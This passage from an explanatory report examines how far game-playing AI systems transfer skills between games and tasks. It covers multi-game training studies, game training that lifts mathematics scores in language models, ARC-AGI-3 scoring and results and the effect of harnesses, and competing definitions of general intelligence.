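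In 2026, another team led by a researcher named Zhang made the clearest attempt to separate the effects of breadth and similarity. According to a summary by Luo and colleagues, the team trained 120 configurations with different amounts of data, numbers of game worlds and model sizes. More data improved play in the training games, while more variety improved transfer to related worlds but did little for distant ones.

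Early in training, the models improved in all kinds of worlds, seemingly because they were learning to use the controls. Later gains appeared only in the training worlds and related ones. So skill with the controls seems to transfer much more widely than knowledge of a particular world. This would explain why NitroGen's pretraining helped so little with game-specific tasks.

*IPR-1* tested which kinds of similarity matter by comparing training games that matched the target on some factor with training games that differed from it. Differences in viewpoint, genre or cause-and-effect structure tended to help, perhaps because they stopped the model from relying on a particular screen layout. Differences in physics or in how demanding the controls were often caused negative transfer. For example, a model that has learned one kind of physics may misjudge movement in a game with another kind.

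The experiment tested training sets that lacked the target's kind of physics. A broader collection might include both kinds, so the result doesn't show that adding games with different physics would do harm. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that models usually did better on new games whose main physical principle matched their training. Inertia was an exception, and the researchers suggest that other categories, such as projectiles, may already have covered it.

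### What a shared model gives up

A model that learns many games may play each of them worse than a specialist would, because the games' gradients can conflict during training and the model has to divide its capacity among them. Zhang and colleagues measured part of this effect by training networks to predict how a game would look after an action. Networks that learned one game each had an average squared error of 0.0121. A single network trained on 200 games had an error of 0.0211 when it received raw key presses and 0.0204 when it received the learned codes. On ten held-out games, these errors roughly doubled, to 0.0430 and 0.0403. The codes had only a small advantage on these games, since they were better than key presses on two of the three error measures but worse on the third.

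Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their full system plays, rather than just predicts the screen, and the results were mixed. They used 200 games and a scale where random play scores 0 and people score 1. On achieving the games' goals, the system averaged 0.49, compared with 0.18 for the same model before training and 0.37 for GPT-5, which had no special training on these games. A single reinforcement learning agent trained across many games with the PPO algorithm did better, with averages between 0.53 and 0.61. The new system scored higher than that agent on survival and exploration, so its main advantage was doing reasonably well on all three measures.

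GameWAM learned Minecraft from about 2.8 billion training tokens, while the Game-TARS family reportedly trained on more than 500 billion. Guo and colleagues compare GameWAM with the version of Game-TARS that trained only on games.

| Average success in Minecraft | Game-TARS (many games) | GameWAM (Minecraft only) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| Using menus and crafting | 39.1% | 60.0% |
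| Combat | 38.1% | 32.2% |

The specialist's higher overall average comes entirely from menus and crafting, for which its developers had generated extra demonstrations with scripts. Another version of Game-TARS, with a different design and additional training on images, text and other computer tasks, scored 72%, 55% and 66%, well above GameWAM on two of the three. The systems also started from different pretrained models, and their tokens are counted differently. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either approach is better, but it does show that a small, well-chosen dataset can compete with a much broader one if the developers know which game the model will play.

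Broad training also barely improved some abilities. NitroGen reacts to a single frame, so it can't plan far ahead or follow instructions, however many games it trains on. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Yi and colleagues (2026) with a similar limit. A small model learned from programs that played two or three browser games, then tried two new games. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with 19 and 12 for the best of the other methods. The second task could not be finished within the 100 steps allowed, so every method scored zero. When scored on progress instead, the model did much better than the other methods in one game and slightly worse in the other.

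### From games to mathematics

All these agents moved between games. With language models, researchers can also test whether practice at games improves very different skills, since the same model can play a card game and answer a mathematics question. These experiments start with a broadly pretrained model and add a second, narrower stage of training on games.

*SPIRAL*, by Liu, Guertler and colleagues, trained language models by having them play simple two-player games against themselves. One of the games was Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. After training on this game alone, a model with 4 billion weights improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. Training on several games improved it further. The model improved less when the researchers instead trained it to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player.

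The size of the gain depended on the starting model. The 4-billion-parameter model had been through pretraining but not the later training that teaches models to answer questions and reason at length. The same method produced an average gain of only 2% in a larger model that had already learned to reason. Much of the first model's gain may therefore have come from general habits, such as working step by step and finishing with a clear answer, that other training could also have taught. That would still be transfer, but it would be little evidence that poker is especially useful for training. The same amount of reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, such as sorting lists, would be a useful comparison.

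Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with pictures in *Play to Generalize*, which introduced the ViGaL method. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects. The model saw no equations, worked solutions or mathematical diagrams during this training, but it became better at mathematics questions that involve pictures. It outperformed some models trained specifically on such questions and kept its general skill at understanding images, which those models had partly lost.

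Snake, in which the player tracks positions on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, while the rotation puzzle helped more with questions about angles and lengths. This is good evidence that something more specific than answer formatting carried over, because better formatting should help with all kinds of question about equally. The pattern also makes the transfer seem less distant, since a grid and a coordinate plane require some of the same reasoning even though they look different.

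Both studies tested models that had already learned mathematics in pretraining. The game training probably made them better at using that knowledge, since a model cannot learn algebra from playing Snake, and a network trained only on the game could not read the questions.

### From mathematics to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the reverse question in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Many developers had given language models extra training in mathematics, partly in the hope that this would improve their reasoning in general. The researchers tested more than 20 such models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They compared the gains with a ratio:

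transferability = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics × 100

If training raises mathematics scores by 20% and scores on other tasks by 5%, the ratio is 25. If the other scores fall by 5%, it is −25, which indicates negative transfer. Most models that improved at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas, and some got worse in those areas.

These models differed in many ways, including size, data and training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating written solutions, and others by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Both groups improved at mathematics. The reinforcement learning group also improved in other areas, while the imitation group often lost general abilities.

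The likely reason is that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, so training mostly adjusts behaviour the model already has. Imitation trains the model to write like someone else, even on questions it could already answer. Huan and colleagues found that the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gave to words both changed much more under imitation. This fits the results of *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, which reported more interference between tasks when models learned from example answers.

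In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a pretrained model scored 0.89 on achieving game goals. Reinforcement learning with PPO raised this to 1.23. When the model first learned to imitate 10,000 recorded human moves, the same reinforcement learning left it at 0.77, below its original score. The researchers blame low-quality recordings, which they think overwrote useful knowledge from pretraining.

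Pretraining by imitation alone can still help transfer, as it did for NitroGen on both held-out games. But NitroGen had no general abilities in language or mathematics to lose, and it learned from far more varied recordings. Imitating a narrow set of examples seems riskiest for a model that already has broad abilities.

### What breadth contributes

Training on a wide range of games seems to help in two ways. It teaches skills that many games share, which is why NitroGen gained most in combat and why the 120 configurations improved early in every kind of world. It also makes it more likely that the training set includes something close to the new game. This second effect can look like general ability if a benchmark's games resemble popular genres, and few of the studies measured how similar the training and test games were in a way that would distinguish the two.

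There is much less evidence that training on many games helps a model with unfamiliar rules. The gains on NitroGen's game-specific tasks were small, more varied training did little to help in very different game worlds, and training on games with different physics could hurt performance. The language-model studies report transfer between tasks that seem much further apart, from Snake to geometry, but those models' earlier training had already included both games and mathematics in some form. General-purpose language models can also solve some unfamiliar games without any game training of this kind, so a model doesn't always need a large collection of recorded play to handle a new game.

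A better test of breadth would keep the total hours of play fixed and vary only the number of games. For instance, researchers could train one model on 10,000 hours from ten games and another on 10,000 hours from a thousand games, then test both on held-out games chosen in advance to be very similar, moderately similar and dissimilar to those in training. If the second model did better only on the very similar games, the benefit of breadth would mainly be that training covered more of the kinds of games people make. A lead on the dissimilar games would suggest that the model had learned something more general about how to approach a game.

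## How today's language models handle unfamiliar games

By September 2026, a general-purpose language model could finish nearly every game in a private set of puzzle games, usually in fewer moves than a typical human tester. The model was not fine-tuned on each game as it played, so it had to adapt in context. Togelius and colleagues had earlier predicted that a language model would almost certainly fail in a game it had not seen, and most of the evidence at the time supported them.

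### Early failures

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tested language models zero-shot on arcade games from the GVGAI framework. Researchers can write new games for this framework quickly because it defines them in a formal language. The models received each screen as a grid of text characters. They often lost track of where things were and made basic planning mistakes.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) used familiar games such as Tetris and Super Mario Bros. and found that simply connecting a model to a game was a poor test. Models misread the screen, small changes in the wording of instructions affected their scores, and their training data might have covered the game. The benchmark therefore includes a harness that helps models read the screen and remember earlier moves.

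In early 2026, Ying and colleagues tested seven models on 100 games adapted from popular ones in app stores. On most of these games, the models scored less than 10% of the human average. The models mostly couldn't pick up new games as people do, and the test was fairly direct because it used versions of games that ordinary people play.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best record of how today's language models handle unfamiliar games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 and described its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

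The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction.

The player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. In cd82, for example, the player must discover that one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

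The designers used only ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. They left out words, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the shared design structure that helps people with commercial games. Dubey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced ladders and spikes with plain blocks. Some of that structure remains, since the levels get harder and players learn something in each one that they need later.

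Every game also had to differ from the others. As a practical test, the designers compared the length of programs that solve the games. They treated games A and B as too similar if

length of one program that solves both ≤ ½ × (length of a program for A + length of a program for B)

Suppose games A and B each need a 200-line program to solve. They are too similar if a single 200-line program can solve both, but they pass if the shortest joint program has 250 lines, even though the two solutions then share 150 lines. This threshold is fairly lenient, so a player might still learn something in one game that helps in another.

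The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the foundation's annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so a score on the public set is a poor guide to how a system would do on the private ones.

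### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a human baseline of 10 actions. A model that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%.

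Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. Suppose a model plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 47%

A model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. If it completes only four levels of a five-level game, its score for that game can't exceed 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

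Because the ratio is squared, a model that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as a human would score only 25% overall. To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A low score can therefore mean either that a model used too many actions or that it could never have found the solution.

Neither thinking nor running a program counts as an action, so a model can take any amount of time to work out its next move or simulate possible moves in code. Counting actions is a sensible way to measure how much of a game a player has to see before understanding it, but it doesn't account for how quickly people think.

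### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize recruited more than 450 members of the public to test candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and could try each game only once. Most games had about ten testers. ARC Prize rejected or revised any game that fewer than two testers could finish.

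ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. In the published records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 12 who played another did.

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so the baseline for a late level comes from the small group who got that far. A score of 100% is therefore well above the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set. The testers also earned more by solving more games within 90 minutes, so they had a reason to hurry even if that wasted a few moves.

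### From under 1% to 100%

Other systems made progress on these games before language models did. In July and August 2025, before the full release, ARC Prize held a preview competition with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It used a small image-processing network with reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those actions. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had visited. Both methods were sophisticated forms of trial and error rather than attempts to understand the rules. The preview used different games from the later tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones below.

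At the launch in March 2026, the best language model on the semi-private set was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of these two models to find out why they failed. The models often noticed what a key did but couldn't turn that observation into a useful rule. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

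The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game as a version of Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. This resembles negative transfer, because knowledge from earlier games made the new one harder. However, no one can test how the same model would have played without that knowledge.

A model could also pass a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions despite being wrong about what a click did. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the model took the same wrong idea into the second level and never recovered. People make this kind of mistake too, though they seem better at noticing that a theory has stopped working.

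Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results for some of the leading models on the semi-private set. The standard harness lets a model keep notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
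| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the other recent figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. *Results* doesn't name the harness used for each score. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, probably with a provider adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness.

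GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $14 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it.

The most capable language models had effectively solved this benchmark by the end of 2026, but many others had not. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%.

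Doing well on similar puzzles without interaction didn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3. In its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55% and 72.44%). Differences between harnesses may account for some of this gap. The rest probably reflects the need to find a goal and choose what to try, which ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require.

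### Writing down the rules

The successful systems mostly work in a similar way. They treat a new game as a small scientific problem and follow a cycle like this:

1. Try an action and record what changes on the screen.
2. Write down a rule that would explain the change.
3. Check whether the rule also fits everything recorded earlier.
4. Use the rules to plan a series of moves towards the likely goal.
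5. Compare the result with the prediction, and revise the rules if it is wrong.

The game ar25 involves mirrored movement, which makes it easy to see why a compact rule is so useful. Suppose a mirror stands at column m and a block at column x. The mirror image then appears at

mirror image = 2m − x

If the mirror is at column 30 and the block is at column 22, the image is at column 38. To get the image to column 45, the player has to move the block seven steps left, to column 15. A player who knows the formula can plan this in advance, but one who knows only that "the other shape moves too" has to experiment.

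The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and formulated equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Opus 5 solved five public games that no earlier model had beaten. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra went further, describing each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

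Other developers built this approach into the harness. In Sergey Rodionov's baseline1, a language model writes the game's rules as a Python program, checks the program, and then uses it to plan. Ryan Brown's Retrodict records every screen and lets the model act on a new theory only after the theory reproduces the recorded history. Checking a theory against old screens takes no actions, so it doesn't lower the model's ARC-AGI-3 score.

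The cycle closely resembles that of EMPA, the agent that Tsividis and colleagues built for simple arcade games. The main difference is that EMPA was given a list of objects and could express rules only in a restricted language, whereas language models have to find the objects themselves and can write any rule they can express in words or code. They learned what kinds of rules to expect during pretraining, which probably included much material about games, puzzles and programming.

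Language models also differ from the general game-playing programs of the 2000s, which were given a formal description of each game. In ARC-AGI-3, a language model has to write the description itself from what it sees.

A model's notes may not record everything that affects its choices, so they are imperfect evidence of how it solves a game. But models play much worse when the harness does not keep their recorded reasoning, which suggests that this reasoning affects their play.

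### How much the harness contributes

OpenAI's researchers looked into the official harness in July after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The score puzzled them because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again before each move.

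The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters if each cell needs one, so the record held at most about 43 screens. A single late level can take 50 actions, so by the later levels the model could easily have lost what it saw in the early ones, which the games depend on players remembering.

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra later found a similar effect on the semi-private games.

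| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the provider adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct it at every step, which it does better with more thinking. Longer thinking also made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions to finish.

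ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which score to trust. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize held that a standard set-up without special settings from each company makes comparisons between models fair. OpenAI argued that no benchmark measures a model alone, and that its own settings were closer to how people use its products. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score. There was also some dispute about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July partly reflected the interface.

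The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the provider adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter contains no strategies for the games and only gives the model access to more of its own earlier work.

Some harnesses include someone's knowledge of a particular game. During development, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model search its history of play with Python code. This is a fairly general tool, but its effect varied greatly between games. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0% with and without it. The tr87 result also shows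 that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and use the controls, so its near-zero scores at launch had some other cause.

Both the models and the way people ran them improved, so the harness can't explain the whole rise in scores. With the standard harness, the best OpenAI score on the semi-private games rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about eight weeks. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, whereas GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on harder ones.

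### Public games and the competition

Some of the highest scores that developers announced in 2026 were for the public games and should be considered separately. The table shows some results from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results that developers report themselves.

| System | Date (2026) | What the harness adds | Public-set score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-Grep-Bash Agent | March | Searches the record of play with code | 50.2% | – |
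| OpenClaw | May | General memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| OPINE-World | July | One agent plays while another rewrites and tests a game engine | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| NVIDIA's NOOA | July | Builds reusable code for modelling games and keeps written notes | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | July | Writes and checks a simulator in Python | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | July | Tests theories against recorded play | 99.9% | $654 |
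| Tycho | July | Can delegate a tested simulator to a second agent | 100% | $2,986 |

These results came before GPT-6 Astra's, which suggests that some earlier models could already play the games well with enough help. OpenClaw's low score suggests that memory and the ability to run code aren't sufficient by themselves. But the systems may have used different language models, so the table can't show how much each harness contributed.

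More seriously, the developers could look at these games while building their systems. Even a developer who writes no game-specific instructions uses information about the games by trying 20 versions of a harness and keeping the one that does best on the 25 public games. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% by replaying human solutions. ARC Prize never uses public scores on its official leaderboard.

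The annual competition is a much better test of general methods, because it uses hidden games and entrants can't rely on a company's largest models. Winning solutions must run offline, and developers must publish them to receive prize money. Tufa Labs, which had also built StochasticGoose, won an early prize in June with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs then won the final in December with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

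*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, built on an open model with 176 billion weights. The system tests theories with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files so they aren't lost when the conversation becomes too long. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the 25 demonstration games and the final ranking. Each run took up to nine hours on a single graphics card.

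The system's weights were not trained on the test games, and it had no learned policy for exploring them. In one entry, however, the system switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent's earlier work. Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices. That makes it hard to say how much this extra training helped, or how much the original model would have achieved with the same files and tools.

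### Could training on similar puzzles explain the gain?

A company could get a high score without seeing the hidden games. It could ask a model to invent thousands of similar games and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful attempts. Repeating this might cover so many kinds of puzzle that little in the hidden games would be new to the model.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor this code, but the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours. Its training data evidently included a good deal of material about these puzzles. This doesn't show that the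 data included the hidden puzzles, but it does mean that the format was no longer new to the model.

The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The public games were available for months before GPT-6 Astra, people had played its games more than a million times by the spring, and a higher score on a well-known benchmark is good publicity.

There are also reasons to doubt that this explains everything. The designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the earlier benchmarks. Three companies reached at least 97% within about ten weeks of one another, while their models were also improving at many other tasks. GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score when it could not keep its reasoning from move to move, which a model that had only memorised types of puzzle would have less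 need to do.

None of this rules out special training, which outsiders can't inspect. The companies' models probably had at least some practice with similar puzzles and also became much better at exploring, remembering and testing ideas. If so, ARC-AGI-3 measures something closer to near transfer than its designers hoped. Similarly, a person who does well on a new logic puzzle after solving many others has learned something useful, but the result is weaker evidence of how well that person would handle a very different kind of problem.

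A cleaner test would use games written after a model's release, in a format different from ARC-AGI-3's, with both the games and the format kept secret until the test. If the leading models still played as efficiently as people, practice on similar games would be a much weaker explanation for their performance. Repeating the test with several formats would show how far the skill extends.

ARC-AGI-3 also covers a narrow kind of game. ARC Prize notes that the rules never involve chance and every game has a fixed goal. The same action in the same situation always gives the same result, so a single observation can settle whether a rule is right. In a game with dice, hidden cards or human opponents, a model would need many more observations and could never be completely certain.

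### Commercial games

Language models have also finished some commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, won the card game Slay the Spire and solved the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words. These are single cases, and people are more likely to publicise successes than failures, so the reports don't show how often models succeed.

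They also involve games that people have written about at length. A language model's training data may include advice on which Pokémon to choose, where to go next and how to beat each opponent, so its success may depend partly on recalling and applying that advice. This is still an impressive kind of transfer from text to play, but it isn't evidence that the model could have learned to play the game without the advice.

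Slay the Spire 2 is a better example of an unfamiliar game, because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data cutoff. Ethan Mollick, a researcher who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model couldn't have memorised a guide to the sequel, but it could have learned a lot from guides to the original, so this looks like near transfer between two closely related games.

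Two other runs took much longer. A language model finished the first-person puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, with the game paused while the model computed its next action, and a run in Minecraft lasted 141 hours. Detailed guides to both games are on the web, so the runs are weak evidence about how models handle unfamiliar games. They are good evidence that a model can keep working towards a distant goal in a 3D world, which the small grids of ARC-AGI-3 don't test.

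Portal sometimes requires players to act at the right moment, but pausing the game also gave the model as long as it needed to choose each move. Models have the same advantage in ARC-AGI-3 because it is turn-based. In a game that keeps moving, a model would have to choose between acting on its first idea and thinking for longer while the situation changes. Near-perfect scores on turn-based puzzles don't show how well it would make that choice.

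## What limited transfer implies for claims of general capability

AlphaZero's strength at chess gives no reason to expect skill at any other task, because its chess network trained on 44 million games and learned nothing but chess. With people, it is often fair to assume that someone who excels at one difficult task is generally capable. A strong human chess player learned the game in a limited number of hours, with a brain that also had to learn everything else. Many people made the same assumption about machines when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and concluded that machines were approaching human intelligence.

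Julian Togelius argued in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) that making a program better at one game doesn't necessarily advance AI in general, because developers who know the game in advance can tune the whole system to it. This was part of the reason for the General Video Game AI competition, which tested programs on games their developers had not seen.

There is little dispute that single-game systems lack general capability. Language models are a harder case because one set of weights can write software, prove theorems and solve unfamiliar puzzle games. Whether that amounts to general capability depends partly on the definition.

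### Learning efficiency, breadth and economic value

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has never had an agreed meaning. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business and technology outlet Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested it as a book title a few years later. Plaat describes AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can, but adds that very few people are equally good at everything. Taken literally, this definition sets a standard that no one person meets.

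François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty increases the more the task differs from what the system has practised. Prior knowledge and experience count only if they are relevant to the task. The table compares three invented systems that all reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5.

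| Invented figures | Prior knowledge | Experience needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The well-prepared system needs the least practice but gets half the fast learner's result, because it started with so much knowledge. The best argument for Chollet's definition is that developers can produce skill at any fixed task with enough training, as the history of game-playing AI shows. A high score may then reflect the developers' effort more than the system's ability to handle situations they didn't foresee. The definition's weakness is that nobody can measure how much of a language model's pretraining was relevant to a given task. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a new game, which are one part of its experience. The designers tried to limit the advantage of prior knowledge,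 but the score doesn't measure that knowledge.

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition based on breadth in 2007. They add up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so simpler environments count for more. A 10-bit program gives an environment a weight of about 1/1,000, and a 20-bit program gives it about 1/1,000,000. Weighting all environments equally would run into the no-free-lunch problem. This definition doesn't favour human tasks, and training for a few tests would barely raise the total. However, no one can calculate the sum, and most of the environments in it interest no one. Ying and colleagues therefore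 replace these environments with the games people could invent and enjoy.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the most practical of the three definitions, because employers and governments need to know what work a system can do, however it learned. Transfer also matters less under this definition, because a company could in principle meet it by training a separate system for each occupation, and poor transfer would only make this more expensive.

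Economically valuable work is also hard to sample. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could do most of the work that has economic value. The best model scored 12% in early November.

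### A test with the 100 most popular games

Togelius and colleagues argued in early 2026 that general game playing remained unsolved. Their proposed test, as described by Popular Science, would require a system to play any of the top 100 games on Steam, a large online store for PC games, or on Apple's iOS App Store. The system could not have trained on the games and would get only as much playing time as a person needs, which NYU Tandon puts at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled person. The researchers wrote that the field was "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

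The best argument for the test is that it would be hard to pass with a narrow skill. Different popular games require quick reactions, long-term planning, reading or an understanding of other players. The time limit rules out learning by millions of attempts, and the list changes as new games come out. A system that passed would have shown far more transfer than one that solved a hundred similar puzzles.

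The test would need more detail to be fair. Guides to popular games are all over the web, so a language model may have read about a game without having trained on playing it. Using only games released after the model's training data ends would largely solve this. The test would also need a definition of success for games without a clear end. Popular Science's example is *Red Dead Redemption*, in which missions have clear outcomes but the overall aim is much vaguer. Results in competitive online games also depend on who else is playing.

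Few players are good at every one of the top 100 games, and ARC Prize's human testers finished only 42% of the games they attempted in the public set. A system that learned 80 of the 100 games as fast as a typical player would fail the test as stated, but might be more versatile than most people.

Other proposals are easier to run. An article in Scientific American proposes the "Gardner test", in which an AI receives the rules of a game only when play begins and gets no human help. The test extends Stanford's general game playing competition. It is easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because ARC-AGI-3 provides no rules. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate new, unpublished games on demand. A language model invents each game and writes its code, a reinforcement learning agent learns it by self-play, and the model being tested then plays against that agent. But a game that one language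 model invents may resemble games in another's training data, and beating the agent means little if it learned the game badly.

### The case that broad training is enough

Many people who consider current models general argue that a system can be general without learning each task from almost nothing. Humans bring years of experience to a new game, and nobody discounts their ability for that reason. On this view, a model has general capability if it has learned from a huge range of material and can adjust to a new task in context, whatever its pretraining contained.

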